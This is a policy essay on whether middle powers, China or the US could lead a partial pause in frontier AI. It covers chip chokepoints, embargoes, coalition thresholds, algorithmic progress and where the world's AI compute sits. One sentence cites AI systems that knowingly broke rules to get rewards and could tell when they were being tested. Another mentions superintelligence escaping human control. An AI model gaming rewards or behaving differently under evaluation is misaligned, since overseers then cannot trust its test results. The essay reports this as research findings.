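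The coalition could also make its pause conditional. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving 2026) defends this approach for AI companies. A company would stop training more capable models, move staff to safety and product work, and resume if its pause did not lead others to pause. Governments could do the same and set a deadline for resuming well before China was likely to catch up. Irving acknowledges that the evidence about whether others were following would be ambiguous, and that companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence. Governments might find it just as difficult to act on, especially if their only information about Chinese training came from satellites and spies.

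### A Chinese-led pause without the United States

Few people defend the reverse arrangement, in which China leads a pause and the United States stays out. China has no lead to give up, and it does not control the chokepoints that American chip designers depend on. At Rhodium's lower estimate for 2027, the United States would have six times China's computing power, so stopping every Chinese chip would remove only about a seventh of the two countries' combined total. Wagman adds that Beijing would have strong reason to abandon its own limits if it believed that American companies were secretly advancing.

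China might have an easier time setting up the institutions. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* predicts that China's influence in international organizations will grow as the Trump administration rejects global rules for AI. But it also warns that those organizations may lose influence, and that the hardest parts of AI oversight will need both countries.

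## The view that middle powers can start without either country

Middle powers could also act first, without the United States or China, and try to make staying out worse for both than joining. The fullest plan for this is in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a paper from late 2025. Its companion, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, explains why these countries might take the risk. A middle power has little chance of building superintelligence first, and on its own it cannot stop the United States or China. It could ally with one of them and hope that its ally wins, which the paper calls "Vassal's Wager". But even if the ally won, kept control of its AI and avoided a major war, the middle power would have no recourse against anything its ally later did to it.

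### How the agreement would work

Members would ban the development of superintelligence under rules like those in MIRI's draft, with inspections to check compliance. The proposal adds pressure on countries that stay out. The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 percent of world GDP and 20 percent of world population. Until then, signatories would give up little and would not have to confront a superpower, but each could see which other countries were willing to join.

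Members would then tightly restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-parties and imports of AI services from them. If a non-party's research became more dangerous, members would impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. They would announce beforehand which research would trigger which penalty, so that non-parties knew the limits. All members would act at the same time, so that a non-party could not easily retaliate against just one of them.

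In extreme cases, members could use force. The agreement would treat egregiously dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which would let members claim a right of self-defense. The United States and China would surely reject that reading of international law, and each has a veto in the UN Security Council. Some middle powers have nuclear weapons, but the plan does not rely much on nuclear threats, because the red lines would be vague and the only penalty would be catastrophic.

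Supporters of this view expect economic pressure to be the main way to bring in the United States and China, if it starts early. Each new member makes trade with the coalition more valuable and exclusion more damaging. Eventually one superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, since the last holdout would be isolated from nearly everyone else. China seems more likely to join first, because it is behind and would lose less from a halt. But if China joined and the United States did not, many in Washington would probably see the coalition as a Chinese alliance, which could make the United States less likely to join.

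The plan also depends on timing. Its authors accept that a superpower might endure even complete isolation for a chance at total victory if it believed superintelligence was close. A critic suggested that this could already be true if leaders thought superintelligence was two to five years away. One of the authors replied that the plan included harsher measures for that reason, and hoped that economic penalties would at least slow the superpowers while middle powers prepared a military deterrent.

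A ban on development would do little direct harm to most members. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power partly by the absence of a frontier developer. Because the best systems come from American companies, limits on imported AI services would hurt members much more, and stopping their own training runs would achieve little. A soft pause led by middle powers would therefore have to rely on what they withheld from others.

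### A membership that passes both thresholds

The GDP threshold is the easier one. On rounded 2025 figures at market exchange rates, the European Union, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada, Australia and Taiwan produce about 30 percent of world output, but they have less than 10 percent of the world's people. Adding Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria would still leave them slightly short of 20 percent. India has almost 18 percent by itself, so a coalition built around rich democracies practically needs it. One plausible list would be:

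| Member | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Main chip chokepoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 18% | 5.5% | Lithography machines and their optics |
| India | 3.5% | 18% | None |
| Japan | 3.5% | 1.5% | Chipmaking tools, wafers and chemicals |
| South Korea | 1.5% | 0.5% | High-bandwidth memory, some advanced chips |
| Canada | 2% | 0.5% | None |
| Total | 28.5% | 26% | |

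Taiwan is missing because most countries do not recognize it as a state, and China would object to it signing. Taiwan could adopt the same export controls without signing.

India and the European Union together would pass both thresholds without any other members, so the agreement could take effect with ASML as the only major chokepoint its members controlled. A group that controlled all the major chokepoints might never qualify because its population was too small. A threshold based on shares of the world's lithography, chip manufacturing and memory would better indicate whether the coalition could put pressure on anyone.

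That matters because the countries with the other chokepoints may be the hardest to recruit. In *The Moonshot*, Anton Leicht (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considers which countries would defy Washington to build a frontier AI system of their own. Leicht thinks the European Union, Canada and Australia might join at short notice, but doubts that South Korea, Japan or Britain would do so reliably, because they need American security guarantees. A coalition to stop American AI would probably have the same trouble. Together with India, the three that might join would pass both thresholds, but they would have neither Korean memory chips nor Japanese chemicals.

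### What the suppliers could withhold

A company's nationality does not determine who controls a chokepoint. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish between the positions a country holds through companies based there and those it holds through factories on its soil, and warn that neither amounts to government control. Micron, for instance, is an American company but makes most of its advanced memory in Taiwan and Japan.

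If ASML refused to sell new machines, chip output might not fall below plan for a year or more, because factories would still have the machines they own and new ones take months to install and prepare for production. Withdrawing maintenance would have a faster effect. ASML's engineers work beside the machines in customers' factories, and Dylan says in *Challenges to Chokepoints* that some repairs require skills people can learn only from experience. China would be vulnerable to this too, because it has imported hundreds of the older immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) says these need constant servicing from ASML.

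ASML, in turn, depends heavily on the United States. It makes EUV machines under a license from the US Department of Energy, and its subsidiary Cymer builds their light sources in San Diego. If Washington blocked exports of those light sources, which it could do, ASML could not finish any more EUV machines.

TSMC could do more damage sooner. An advanced chip takes roughly three or four months to make, so Nvidia would run short within months if TSMC refused new orders, and immediately if it refused to ship finished chips. The United States is slowly expanding its own manufacturing. Ahram Online's *America's Many Chip Vulnerabilities* cites an older industry estimate that planned investments would give the country almost 30 percent of the world's capacity for chips below ten nanometers by 2032. That would weaken Taiwan's position over several years, but it would not protect American companies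 from an embargo that started soon.

Taiwan, however, probably has the most to lose by using this power, because it relies on American weapons and the possibility of American help to deter a Chinese attack. A Taiwanese government would need an extraordinary reason to stop supplying its main protector. Bloomberg Economics (2026) already describes growing uncertainty about American support, and estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world economy about $10.6 trillion in its first year.

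SK Hynix and Samsung could withhold high-bandwidth memory. Chip designers build each AI processor around a particular generation of this memory, so they cannot switch to ordinary memory, and deliveries would probably suffer once stocks ran out. Micron is the main alternative supplier, but Taiwan and Japan would have some say over its output because it has factories there. Samsung could also stop making advanced processors for American customers, although Washington might try to keep its Texas factories running. South Korea depends on American troops and the American nuclear guarantee to deter North Korea, and SK Hynix and Samsung rely on American technology and sell to American chip designers.

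Japanese companies supply wafers, chipmaking tools and specialized chemicals, including photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on which a lithography machine prints its pattern. Photoresist deteriorates in storage, so a factory cannot keep years of it in reserve, and a complete cutoff could stop production within months. In 2019 Japan took a milder step, tightening export licensing for three chip materials going to South Korea. Korean chipmakers kept their factories running and looked for other suppliers. Japan, too, relies on the United States for its defense.

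These companies also depend on each other. War on the Rocks, a publication on military affairs, points out that TSMC needs ASML's machines, which need German lasers and optics, and that the industry also needs Japanese chemicals and mostly American design software. Because chipmaking needs all of these suppliers, a coalition and the United States could each deny chips to the other.

Even a complete embargo on new chips would only slow American AI, because chips already in data centers would keep running. Computing power for frontier training normally grows 4.2-fold a year, and algorithms improve threefold. With algorithmic improvement alone, a year's progress would take about two years and four months, so a two-year embargo would delay American AI by a little over one year. Developers could shorten the delay by moving chips from serving customers to training, but with fewer chips for experiments,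 their algorithms might also improve more slowly.

### The Dutch lithography talks

The Netherlands has already negotiated with the United States over ASML, and the record gives little support to the idea that a chokepoint brings influence. IEP@BU's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip* reports that in 2019, before ASML had shipped any EUV machines to China, the United States persuaded the Dutch prime minister not to renew the export license. A longer dispute followed over the immersion machines. Dylan, who previously led policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed senior former officials from both governments about it.

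In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of 11 types of chipmaking equipment and pressed its allies to do the same. President Biden raised the matter with Prime Minister Mark Rutte in January 2023, and the two governments reached an unpublished deal later that month. The Dutch introduced controls on the most advanced immersion machines in June. That October the United States claimed authority over some less advanced models as well, because they contained American technology. The Netherlands adopted matching controls in September 2024, which returned those licensing decisions to the Dutch government.

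Some of this looks like Dutch influence. The Americans accepted losses for their own companies first, which one official called a "down payment". ASML also got time to sell more machines, because Dutch licenses issued in September 2023 allowed shipments until January 2024. It reportedly sent China 21 DUV machines in October and 16 in November. China's share of the company's sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023.

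The interviews, however, suggest that the Dutch acted under American pressure. Former officials said that the two sides had agreed the schedule in advance, and that the Dutch revoked licenses soon after Washington learned how many machines ASML was shipping. One former American official said the Netherlands acted "because the United States was forcing them to". The Americans could have imposed their rules from the start, but held back mainly because Biden wanted to repair alliances. No interviewee gave fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for waiting.

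These are the recollections of a small group, and American officials may like to remember being in control. A larger problem is that the case tested a different kind of demand. Washington wanted the Dutch to stop selling machines to China, and American export law could block those sales. A coalition embargo would require the Dutch to stop selling to American customers. Export law cannot force ASML to deliver a machine or send an engineer to Arizona, and if Washington retaliated by cutting off the light sources, it would make the shortage worse.

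The Dutch could therefore refuse more effectively than the talks suggest. But the United States could retaliate through trade, finance or defense, and several interviewees could not imagine the Dutch winning such a contest. Dylan says withholding EUV machines would likely lead to mutually assured destruction "at best".

The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), a bill, would direct the administration to seek further allied controls on exports of chipmaking equipment to China and on the servicing of machines in certain Chinese factories. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says that ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can still service advanced tools there, while American toolmakers cannot. Allies would have 150 days to match the American rules before Washington imposed restrictions itself, although the administration could grant more time, according to a summary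 from the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), one of the bill's sponsors. The bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

The Dutch government has resisted the bill while moving closer to the United States. In June it joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on chip and AI supply chains, in the same week that it lobbied Washington against the bill (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). By November it was calling the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). A government that objects this openly may be willing to bargain harder in future. But it was defending its right to sell machines, and a pause would require it to give up sales.

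### Which superpower an embargo would hurt more

China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, according to an October 6, 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI traced chips through the economy using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and modeled both a disruption in Taiwan and a separation of the two countries' supply chains. The figure covers whole economies, so an embargo would not necessarily slow Chinese AI 2.7 times as much.

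The estimate suggests that China has a stronger economic reason than the United States to avoid an embargo, which supports the idea that China might join first. But if the coalition treated both countries alike, the United States could expect China to suffer more. An American government that cared mainly about staying ahead of China might then decide to wait, even if the embargo hurt the United States considerably.

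Even so, supply pressure can work on the United States. *Tech War 2.0* (2025), from the European Union's security studies institute (EUISS), concludes that China made the United States retreat in 2025 by sharply cutting exports of critical minerals. American officials began bargaining over technology controls they had described as non-negotiable national security measures.

Dylan gives three conditions that help explain why China succeeded where the Netherlands did not. The other side must be unable to replace the supplies it loses, it must suffer more than the country withholding them, and that country must be able to survive retaliation for long enough. China could plausibly meet all three. The Netherlands clearly meets the first, but it would probably lose much of ASML's business if it withheld supplies, and it could not hold out for long against American pressure in other areas.

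A coalition could improve its members' chances on the last two conditions by sharing losses and withholding several things at once. *The Future's Not Set*, guywj's reply to Leicht on Substack, makes this case for pooling chokepoints. Dutch machines, Korean memory and Japanese equipment are each fragile sources of power, but a country facing the loss of all three would have more reason to negotiate. The essay proposes using the pool to bargain for access to American AI, but the same pool could support a pause.

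Pooling does not remove every difficulty. *The Limits of Leverage*, an earlier essay by guywj, points out that ASML sells to only a handful of markets and improves its machines with the help of its leading customers. Cutting off some of those customers would hurt ASML's finances and could erode its technical lead. It would also push them to develop substitutes, so a chokepoint may be most useful the first time a country uses it. The plan estimates that the United States and China could build their own supply chains in a handful of years. That is longer than a soft pause but much shorter than the open-ended ban the plan envisions.

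### Picking members off one by one

The United States could break up the coalition by offering one member a good deal, threatening another, and waiting for the rest to lose confidence. A critic of the plan made this objection soon after its publication, arguing that members might promise to share the losses from retaliation, but that American pressure on individual countries would make early defection attractive.

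One author called this a good point and said the first version had not addressed it. The author suggested very heavy penalties for members that defected, but relied mainly on their leaders' conviction. Leaders who joined for superficial reasons would be easy to tempt away, the author argued, but those who expected superintelligence either to kill everyone or to leave their country at the mercy of the United States would be much harder to tempt, because no trade concession would be worth either outcome.

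This is a reasonable answer for a government that already believes it, but few governments act as though they do. Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that middle powers do not grasp the scope and speed of AI progress and are damaging their position as a result. An election may also replace a convinced prime minister with one who is not.

The United States can apply the pressure in many ways. It threatened Canada with a 100 percent tariff if Canada went ahead with a trade deal with China, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't fall for the middle-power mirage*. Leicht imagines the United States offering Britain large data center investments and a broad exemption from export controls, and doubts that Britain would refuse. In an interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Leicht recalled that American negotiators had brought food safety standards into talks on a technology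 agreement with Britain. Disputes over AI can easily spread to other subjects, including intelligence sharing and support for Ukraine.

For the frontier AI project, Leicht proposes that members put most of their money and other resources into a shared pool that no defector could take back. A coalition for a pause could copy this by requiring a large deposit from each member, which the member would forfeit if it left. This would make leaving expensive, but the coalition would still lose any chokepoint in a departing country, such as ASML if the Netherlands left.

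Whether one departure would ruin the coalition depends on which country leaves. Canada's departure would change little. If South Korea began selling memory again, American companies could get around most of the memory embargo, and Japan would have less reason to maintain its own part of the embargo. Companies in the coalition countries may also work against their governments. During the lithography dispute, Dutch officials were surprised by how many machines ASML was selling to China.

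### Leicht's doubts about chokepoints and pauses

Leicht thinks chokepoints are normally of limited use, but allows an exception. If middle powers tried to build their own frontier AI, which he estimates would cost $500 billion over four years, they would need American chips. They could use the machines, materials and memory they supply as a "coercion shield", threatening to withhold them if Washington blocked the chip sales. Nvidia depends on those supplies, so it would have a strong reason to lobby for the coalition.

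Leicht considers this a highly risky bet, even though the United States would only have to keep selling chips to a project it might not take seriously. Under a pause, it would have to stop its most important AI work. Nvidia would be unlikely to help, since a successful pause would destroy much of the demand for its products. Since the shield might fail even for that project, it is much less likely to work for a pause.

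Leicht also doubts that a pause would be fair in practice. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), a summary of the podcast interview, reports his argument that an equal slowdown would hurt the United States more. The United States has bet heavily on advanced AI, while China would gain time to catch up in chipmaking and spread AI through its economy. He thinks getting Washington to agree would be nearly impossible, and getting Beijing to offer something in return even harder. He prefers a narrower ban on closed loops in which AI systems keep improving themselves, because governments could barely monitor such loops. Middle powers would still need a way to make the United States accept that ban.

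### Trading chips for access

Many advisers think that middle powers should use their position to get better AI. The events of June 2026 strengthened their case by showing allied governments that an American domestic decision could cut them off from the best AI overnight. On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Lawfare. Leicht writes that the order shut down Fable for everyone, with hardly any consideration of the effect on allies. The government lifted the controls on Fable about three weeks later (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*).

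Leicht's preferred response is "compute for access". Middle powers would quickly build data centers for American AI companies, which need more computing capacity to run their models, and in return would ask for access to any model sold on the American market. He recommends contracts with the companies because agreements with the US government are easier to disrupt. If Washington later restricted access, companies with billions of dollars invested abroad would lobby for exemptions. He expects this to work for commercial products, but thinks access to the most sensitive systems would also require shared security standards.

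Forethought, a research organization, suggests that middle powers bargain harder. It says they should supply the United States with chips and diplomatic support in its competition with China, and insist on frontier AI for their businesses and armed forces in return. If the United States refused, Forethought says, they should be ready to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought admits that this is far outside mainstream opinion, but argues that the United States has little reason to share its AI with countries that have no alternative.

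Other institutions recommend less confrontational versions. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, points to the United Arab Emirates, which used its capital and energy to gain privileged access to American AI while accepting dependence on American technology. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* advises middle powers to pool their strengths in industrial AI without confronting either superpower.

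Access has a political advantage over a pause, because a minister can show voters cheaper software or a new data center but cannot show them a disaster that a pause prevented. Each government can also make its own access deal without relying on a coalition to hold together. But each deal would commit the government to supplying the industry that a pause would stop, and would give its own companies a reason to oppose a pause.

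The two strategies partly overlap. Data centers built for American companies in Canada or Norway would put more of the world's chips within reach of those governments, which could shut them down by cutting the power. Forethought suggests that middle powers might eventually demand kill switches on data centers in the United States, so that they could respond if Washington took their chips and then withdrew access. It also says they should demand a pause if the United States seemed about to dominate the world, though it expects Washington might refuse. By then the American advantage could be so large that withholding chips would no longer matter much.

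## The view that a partial pause fails or does harm

Some critics think a pause by only some countries would achieve nothing or make matters worse. They argue that it would let less careful developers take the lead, and that better algorithms would soon make up for the missing chips. A related view is that governments should prepare their societies for dangerous AI instead of negotiating a pact that the United States or China will reject.

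### Handing the lead to the less cautious

Opponents of a pause were already making this case in 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model. They wanted supporters to defend the pause governments would realistically adopt, which would cover some Western countries, rather than an ideal global one. They argued that under a partial pause, the researchers who cared least about safety would move to countries outside it or rent chips in those countries from home. Governments outside the pause would spend more on AI while they had a chance to get ahead, and the pause would have to end before they caught up.

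These critics also expected a pause to harm safety research. Researchers learn to control AI by building systems and fixing their faults, and a pause would have left them with GPT-4 and weaker models, which the critics thought developers could already control fairly well. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so developers could make a sudden and dangerous jump when it ended. Supporters and critics both call this stored-up potential an overhang. The critics expected chip performance for a given price to double every 2.5 years, or grow 16-fold over ten years. At that rate, it would grow only about 1.7-fold over a two-year soft pause.

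The deadline is now much closer, with Chinese models only about six months behind. The point about safety research has weakened, because a pause today would leave researchers with far more to study. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite AI systems that knowingly broke rules to get a reward, and others that could often tell when they were being tested. But a soft pause, unlike a cap on the size of training runs, would also take away most of the chips researchers need to investigate such behavior.

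The critics also assumed that AI would advance gradually unless a pause interrupted it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, now thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, made with AI's help, could come as early as 2027. If he is right, AI might advance suddenly even without a pause.

Leading companies have also begun to discuss limits. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed "common limits" that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behavior better. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing some of Anthropic's own data and offering to work on shared measures. Both work for American companies, so their interest makes the American-only slowdown that critics warned about more likely but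 does little to bring in China.

Whether China would exploit an American slowdown is less certain. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing toward superintelligence, and think that talk of a race could push it into one. But they also describe the "unilateralist's curse", in which many actors decide separately whether something is safe and the least cautious one determines the outcome. So even if China is not racing, it could go ahead during an American slowdown if it judged the next step safer than the Americans did.

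The argument that a pause would backfire by letting a more reckless country overtake those who pause is strongest against a pause led by the United States, because it has a lead to lose. Middle powers without a frontier developer have no such lead, so if they stopped their own training runs, they might lose some researchers but would not let a more reckless country overtake them.

### Better algorithms on the same chips

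A limit on chips does not stop people from finding better ways to use them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives three similar estimates of how quickly this happens. Epoch AI found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, Amodei guessed that efficiency improved about fourfold a year, and a third estimate was about threefold. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a much wider range, from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

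The effect of a partial pause depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose that non-parties keep a tenth or a hundredth of the world's AI computing power and get no new chips. The table shows how long it would take before better algorithms let them match what all the world's AI chips could do when the pause began.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | With 10% of the computing power | With 1% |
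|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 4 times | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

At the slower rates, a soft pause could run for most or all of its length before this happened, but at the fastest rate, even the deepest cut in Buterin's range would remain effective for little more than a year.

Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, wants governments to preserve their ability to stop AI development, but concludes that restraint would have to be global. A halt of more than a few months would probably require governments to restrict some AI research as well as chips. A partial coalition could impose these restrictions only in its own territory.

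Barnett also explains why a single failure could be permanent. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but it can run on a cluster of a few. The files for the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. If a non-party trained a dangerous model and its files leaked, people inside the coalition could run it too. Governments would then have to monitor very small groups of chips, including those that a pause on large data centers would have ignored.

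Rendall and colleagues write that in the long run better algorithms will probably let people develop superintelligence on widely accessible hardware, but they give no date. If that takes decades, this is a serious objection to MIRI's open-ended halt but a minor one to a pause of a year or two.

### What OpenAI's loss figures mean for a state with few chips

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code.

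In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next piece of text used to rise by about 2 percent a year and now rises by about 17 percent.

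Loss also falls when a developer uses more chips or better data, and the curve does not separate these causes, so it does not show that algorithms are improving seven times faster. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary research at once, and trained larger models with computing power it already had. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, which fits this account. gw offers this only as a baseline that other explanations need to improve on. But if it is right, a state with few chips could not repeat much of the acceleration, because it would lack the computing power to train the larger models.

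The loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. It leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models practice tasks and developers reward good results. Lorica notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. Abilities therefore improved considerably during the years when the loss was nearly flat, and their recent acceleration is probably much less than sevenfold. The test sample was also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may come from the way OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

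Even real algorithmic gains may be less useful to a state with few chips. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, the same method makes a 10²⁰ FLOP run 1.1 times as efficient and a 10²⁵ FLOP run four times as efficient.

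In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models in small runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, well below the usual estimate of threefold a year. Private methods may have improved faster, but a state with few chips would first have to obtain them.

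Such a state could still gain from OpenAI's progress if the methods worked at its own scale and reached it through publication, theft or hiring. The METR finding is more worrying if the United States stays out of the pause, because American companies would have the new methods and the chips to use them. The finding also makes any fixed forecast of algorithmic progress risky, since OpenAI's curve changed sharply within a few months.

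### Whether a short delay is still worth having

Supporters of a pause can reply that algorithmic research uses computing power, so taking away chips slows the research too. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, a study of ways to slow AI, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) expect a spike in progress if companies move chips away from research and then move them back. Davidson's point about scale also supports this reply, because researchers may need large experiments to find out whether a method works in large models.

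But some useful experiments need very little compute. At full speed, one H100 could finish the largest of Patel and Han's training runs in less than three hours, so even a 99 percent cut would leave enough chips for a great many such runs. The reply also applies only to chips that the pause covers. If the United States took part, research at the leading companies would slow and China would have less to copy. If it stayed out, those companies would continue their research as before, unless an embargo kept new chips from them.

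Larsen and colleagues also examined a version of Pachocki's proposal in which developers would stop training models with a lower pretraining loss for at least a few months but could continue their research. Companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them in larger models. Others could steal these algorithms, and a company that broke the limit could catch up very quickly. A chip pause has the same weakness, and it would leave chips unused as well as algorithms.

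They support the limit anyway. They think an overhang is harmful on balance only if the faster progress afterward does more harm than the extra time did good, and that governments could reduce the jump by lifting the limit gradually. Suppose a one-year pause delays a dangerous system by only six months, because developers make up the other six by moving faster afterward. Society gains six months overall but has less time to react once the pause ends.

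Whether that is a good trade depends on when safety work is most productive. The critics of 2023 thought researchers learned most from the newest models, which would make the final months especially valuable. Larsen and colleagues think safety methods, security and society's preparations are already inadequate, so extra time would be useful now. Their case seems stronger than it would have been in 2023, because today's models already show some of the behavior researchers need to understand. But it only holds if the pause delays the leading developers, which a coalition without them may not achieve.

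### Resilience instead of a pact

Resilience is a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, for example by repairing vulnerable software quickly or detecting a disease outbreak early. A country can improve its resilience without permission from the United States or China, and the work remains useful even if both reject every treaty.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and want to make it central. They regard advanced AI as a transformative technology, but expect the pace at which people and organizations change to limit its effects more than the pace of AI progress does. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the picture of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent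 species.

On this view, a middle power that spent years building a coalition against American AI could suffer serious trade and security losses for a pause that might never start. It could instead use the same officials and money to make its hospitals and power grid harder to attack. This is a persuasive case against an embargo that would cause such losses, but a much less persuasive one against joining an agreement that would require little of the country. Kapoor and colleagues sum up their position in four theses that do not mention a pause, and a government could accept all four and still support a pause.

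If hospitals and governments take years to adapt, that can also be a reason to want a pause, because an extra year before the next generation of AI would help them more. But a soft pause is a clumsy way to give them that year, because defenders would lose most of the AI tools they use to find and fix weaknesses. A cap on training runs would let them keep those tools.

Resilience also has limits. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that AI will help attackers more than defenders, for instance by making new biological weapons easier to invent. They consider steering AI toward uses that favor defenders promising, but say more research is needed on whether and how this can work. Better hospitals and software would help after many kinds of attack, but would do little against a superintelligence that had escaped human control, the danger MIRI most wants to prevent.

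### Building the means before there is agreement

A partial scheme could also be useful as preparation, even if its members never expected to pause alone. Barnett recommends that governments begin tracking AI chips, require tamper-resistant location checks in the next generation, and fund research into monitoring that can distinguish training from everyday use. They could also encourage small buyers to rent computing power from large data centers instead of buying chips that would be hard to find later. Barnett expects these measures to cost relatively little today. A few countries could start many of them, although chip designers and manufacturers would need to cooperate on changes to the chips.

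Barnett's ranking of the obstacles strengthens the case for starting early. A new government or a frightening accident could reverse a state's refusal to accept international verification. But the spread of untracked chips is difficult to reverse, and algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse. If governments wait for the United States and China to agree before acting, they may no longer be able to enforce an agreement by the time they get one.

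Preparation could still come too late. Ansari cites estimates that chips with secure controls would not be in general use until mid-2032 at the earliest. If algorithms improved threefold a year until then, the computation needed to match today's leading systems would fall about 400-fold, and a training run that now takes 100,000 H100s would take about 240. The scheme could then no longer prevent anyone with a few hundred untracked chips from training such a system, though it might still restrain the development of far more capable ones.

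## How much computing power a partial coalition would leave outside

A coalition can only cut the computing power it covers, so the effect of a partial pause depends on which countries have the world's AI chips. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated from customs records and domestic production data that, since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries together.

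Customs records are useful because almost all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan and then cross a border to reach a data center. The Taiwanese site Yam News reported in an October 2026 article on the estimate that the American share is still growing. The United States took 78 percent of the computing power that countries added in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about a tenth of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker models.

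### Counting by location, owner and user

Other estimates of China's share range from 5 to 15 percent, mostly because they measure different things. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned about a quarter. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to the same data.

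A third count uses a dataset introduced in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers large clusters that researchers could identify from public information. According to Epoch AI, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in these clusters in May 2025, and China had 15 percent. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese data as a lower bound because coverage is limited and China reveals little about its computing infrastructure. China's true share could still be below 15 percent, since the dataset may also miss clusters in other countries.

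China's share of the world's computing power also depends on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts it at 11.5 percent in gigawatts of electric power but only about 5 percent in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. An intelligence agency that judged Chinese computing power by data centers' power supply could therefore overestimate it about twofold.

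If each government enforces the pause on its own territory, by inspecting data centers or cutting their electricity, the location count is the relevant one. If governments instead give orders to their own companies, wherever those companies keep their chips, the ownership count is the better guide. If the United States joined, enforcing the pause through companies could be fairly simple, because orders to five of them would cover 71 percent of the world's AI computing power.

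A coalition without the United States or China would cover much less computing power if it enforced a pause through the companies that own the chips. All owners other than those five companies and the Chinese ones hold about 24 percent of computing power, and some of that belongs to American firms such as SpaceX and CoreWeave. A coalition of middle powers would do better to control the data centers on its own territory, including those owned by American companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes foreign data centers as fairly common for the big American companies, but does not estimate how much computing power they hold.

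The gap between location and ownership could become much larger. The Emirati company G42 plans to build a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and operate it with several American companies. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the finished site would hold 20 million H100-equivalents. That is about as much computing power as chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If the campus reaches that size, the United Arab Emirates could matter more to a pause than most countries with AI companies of their own.

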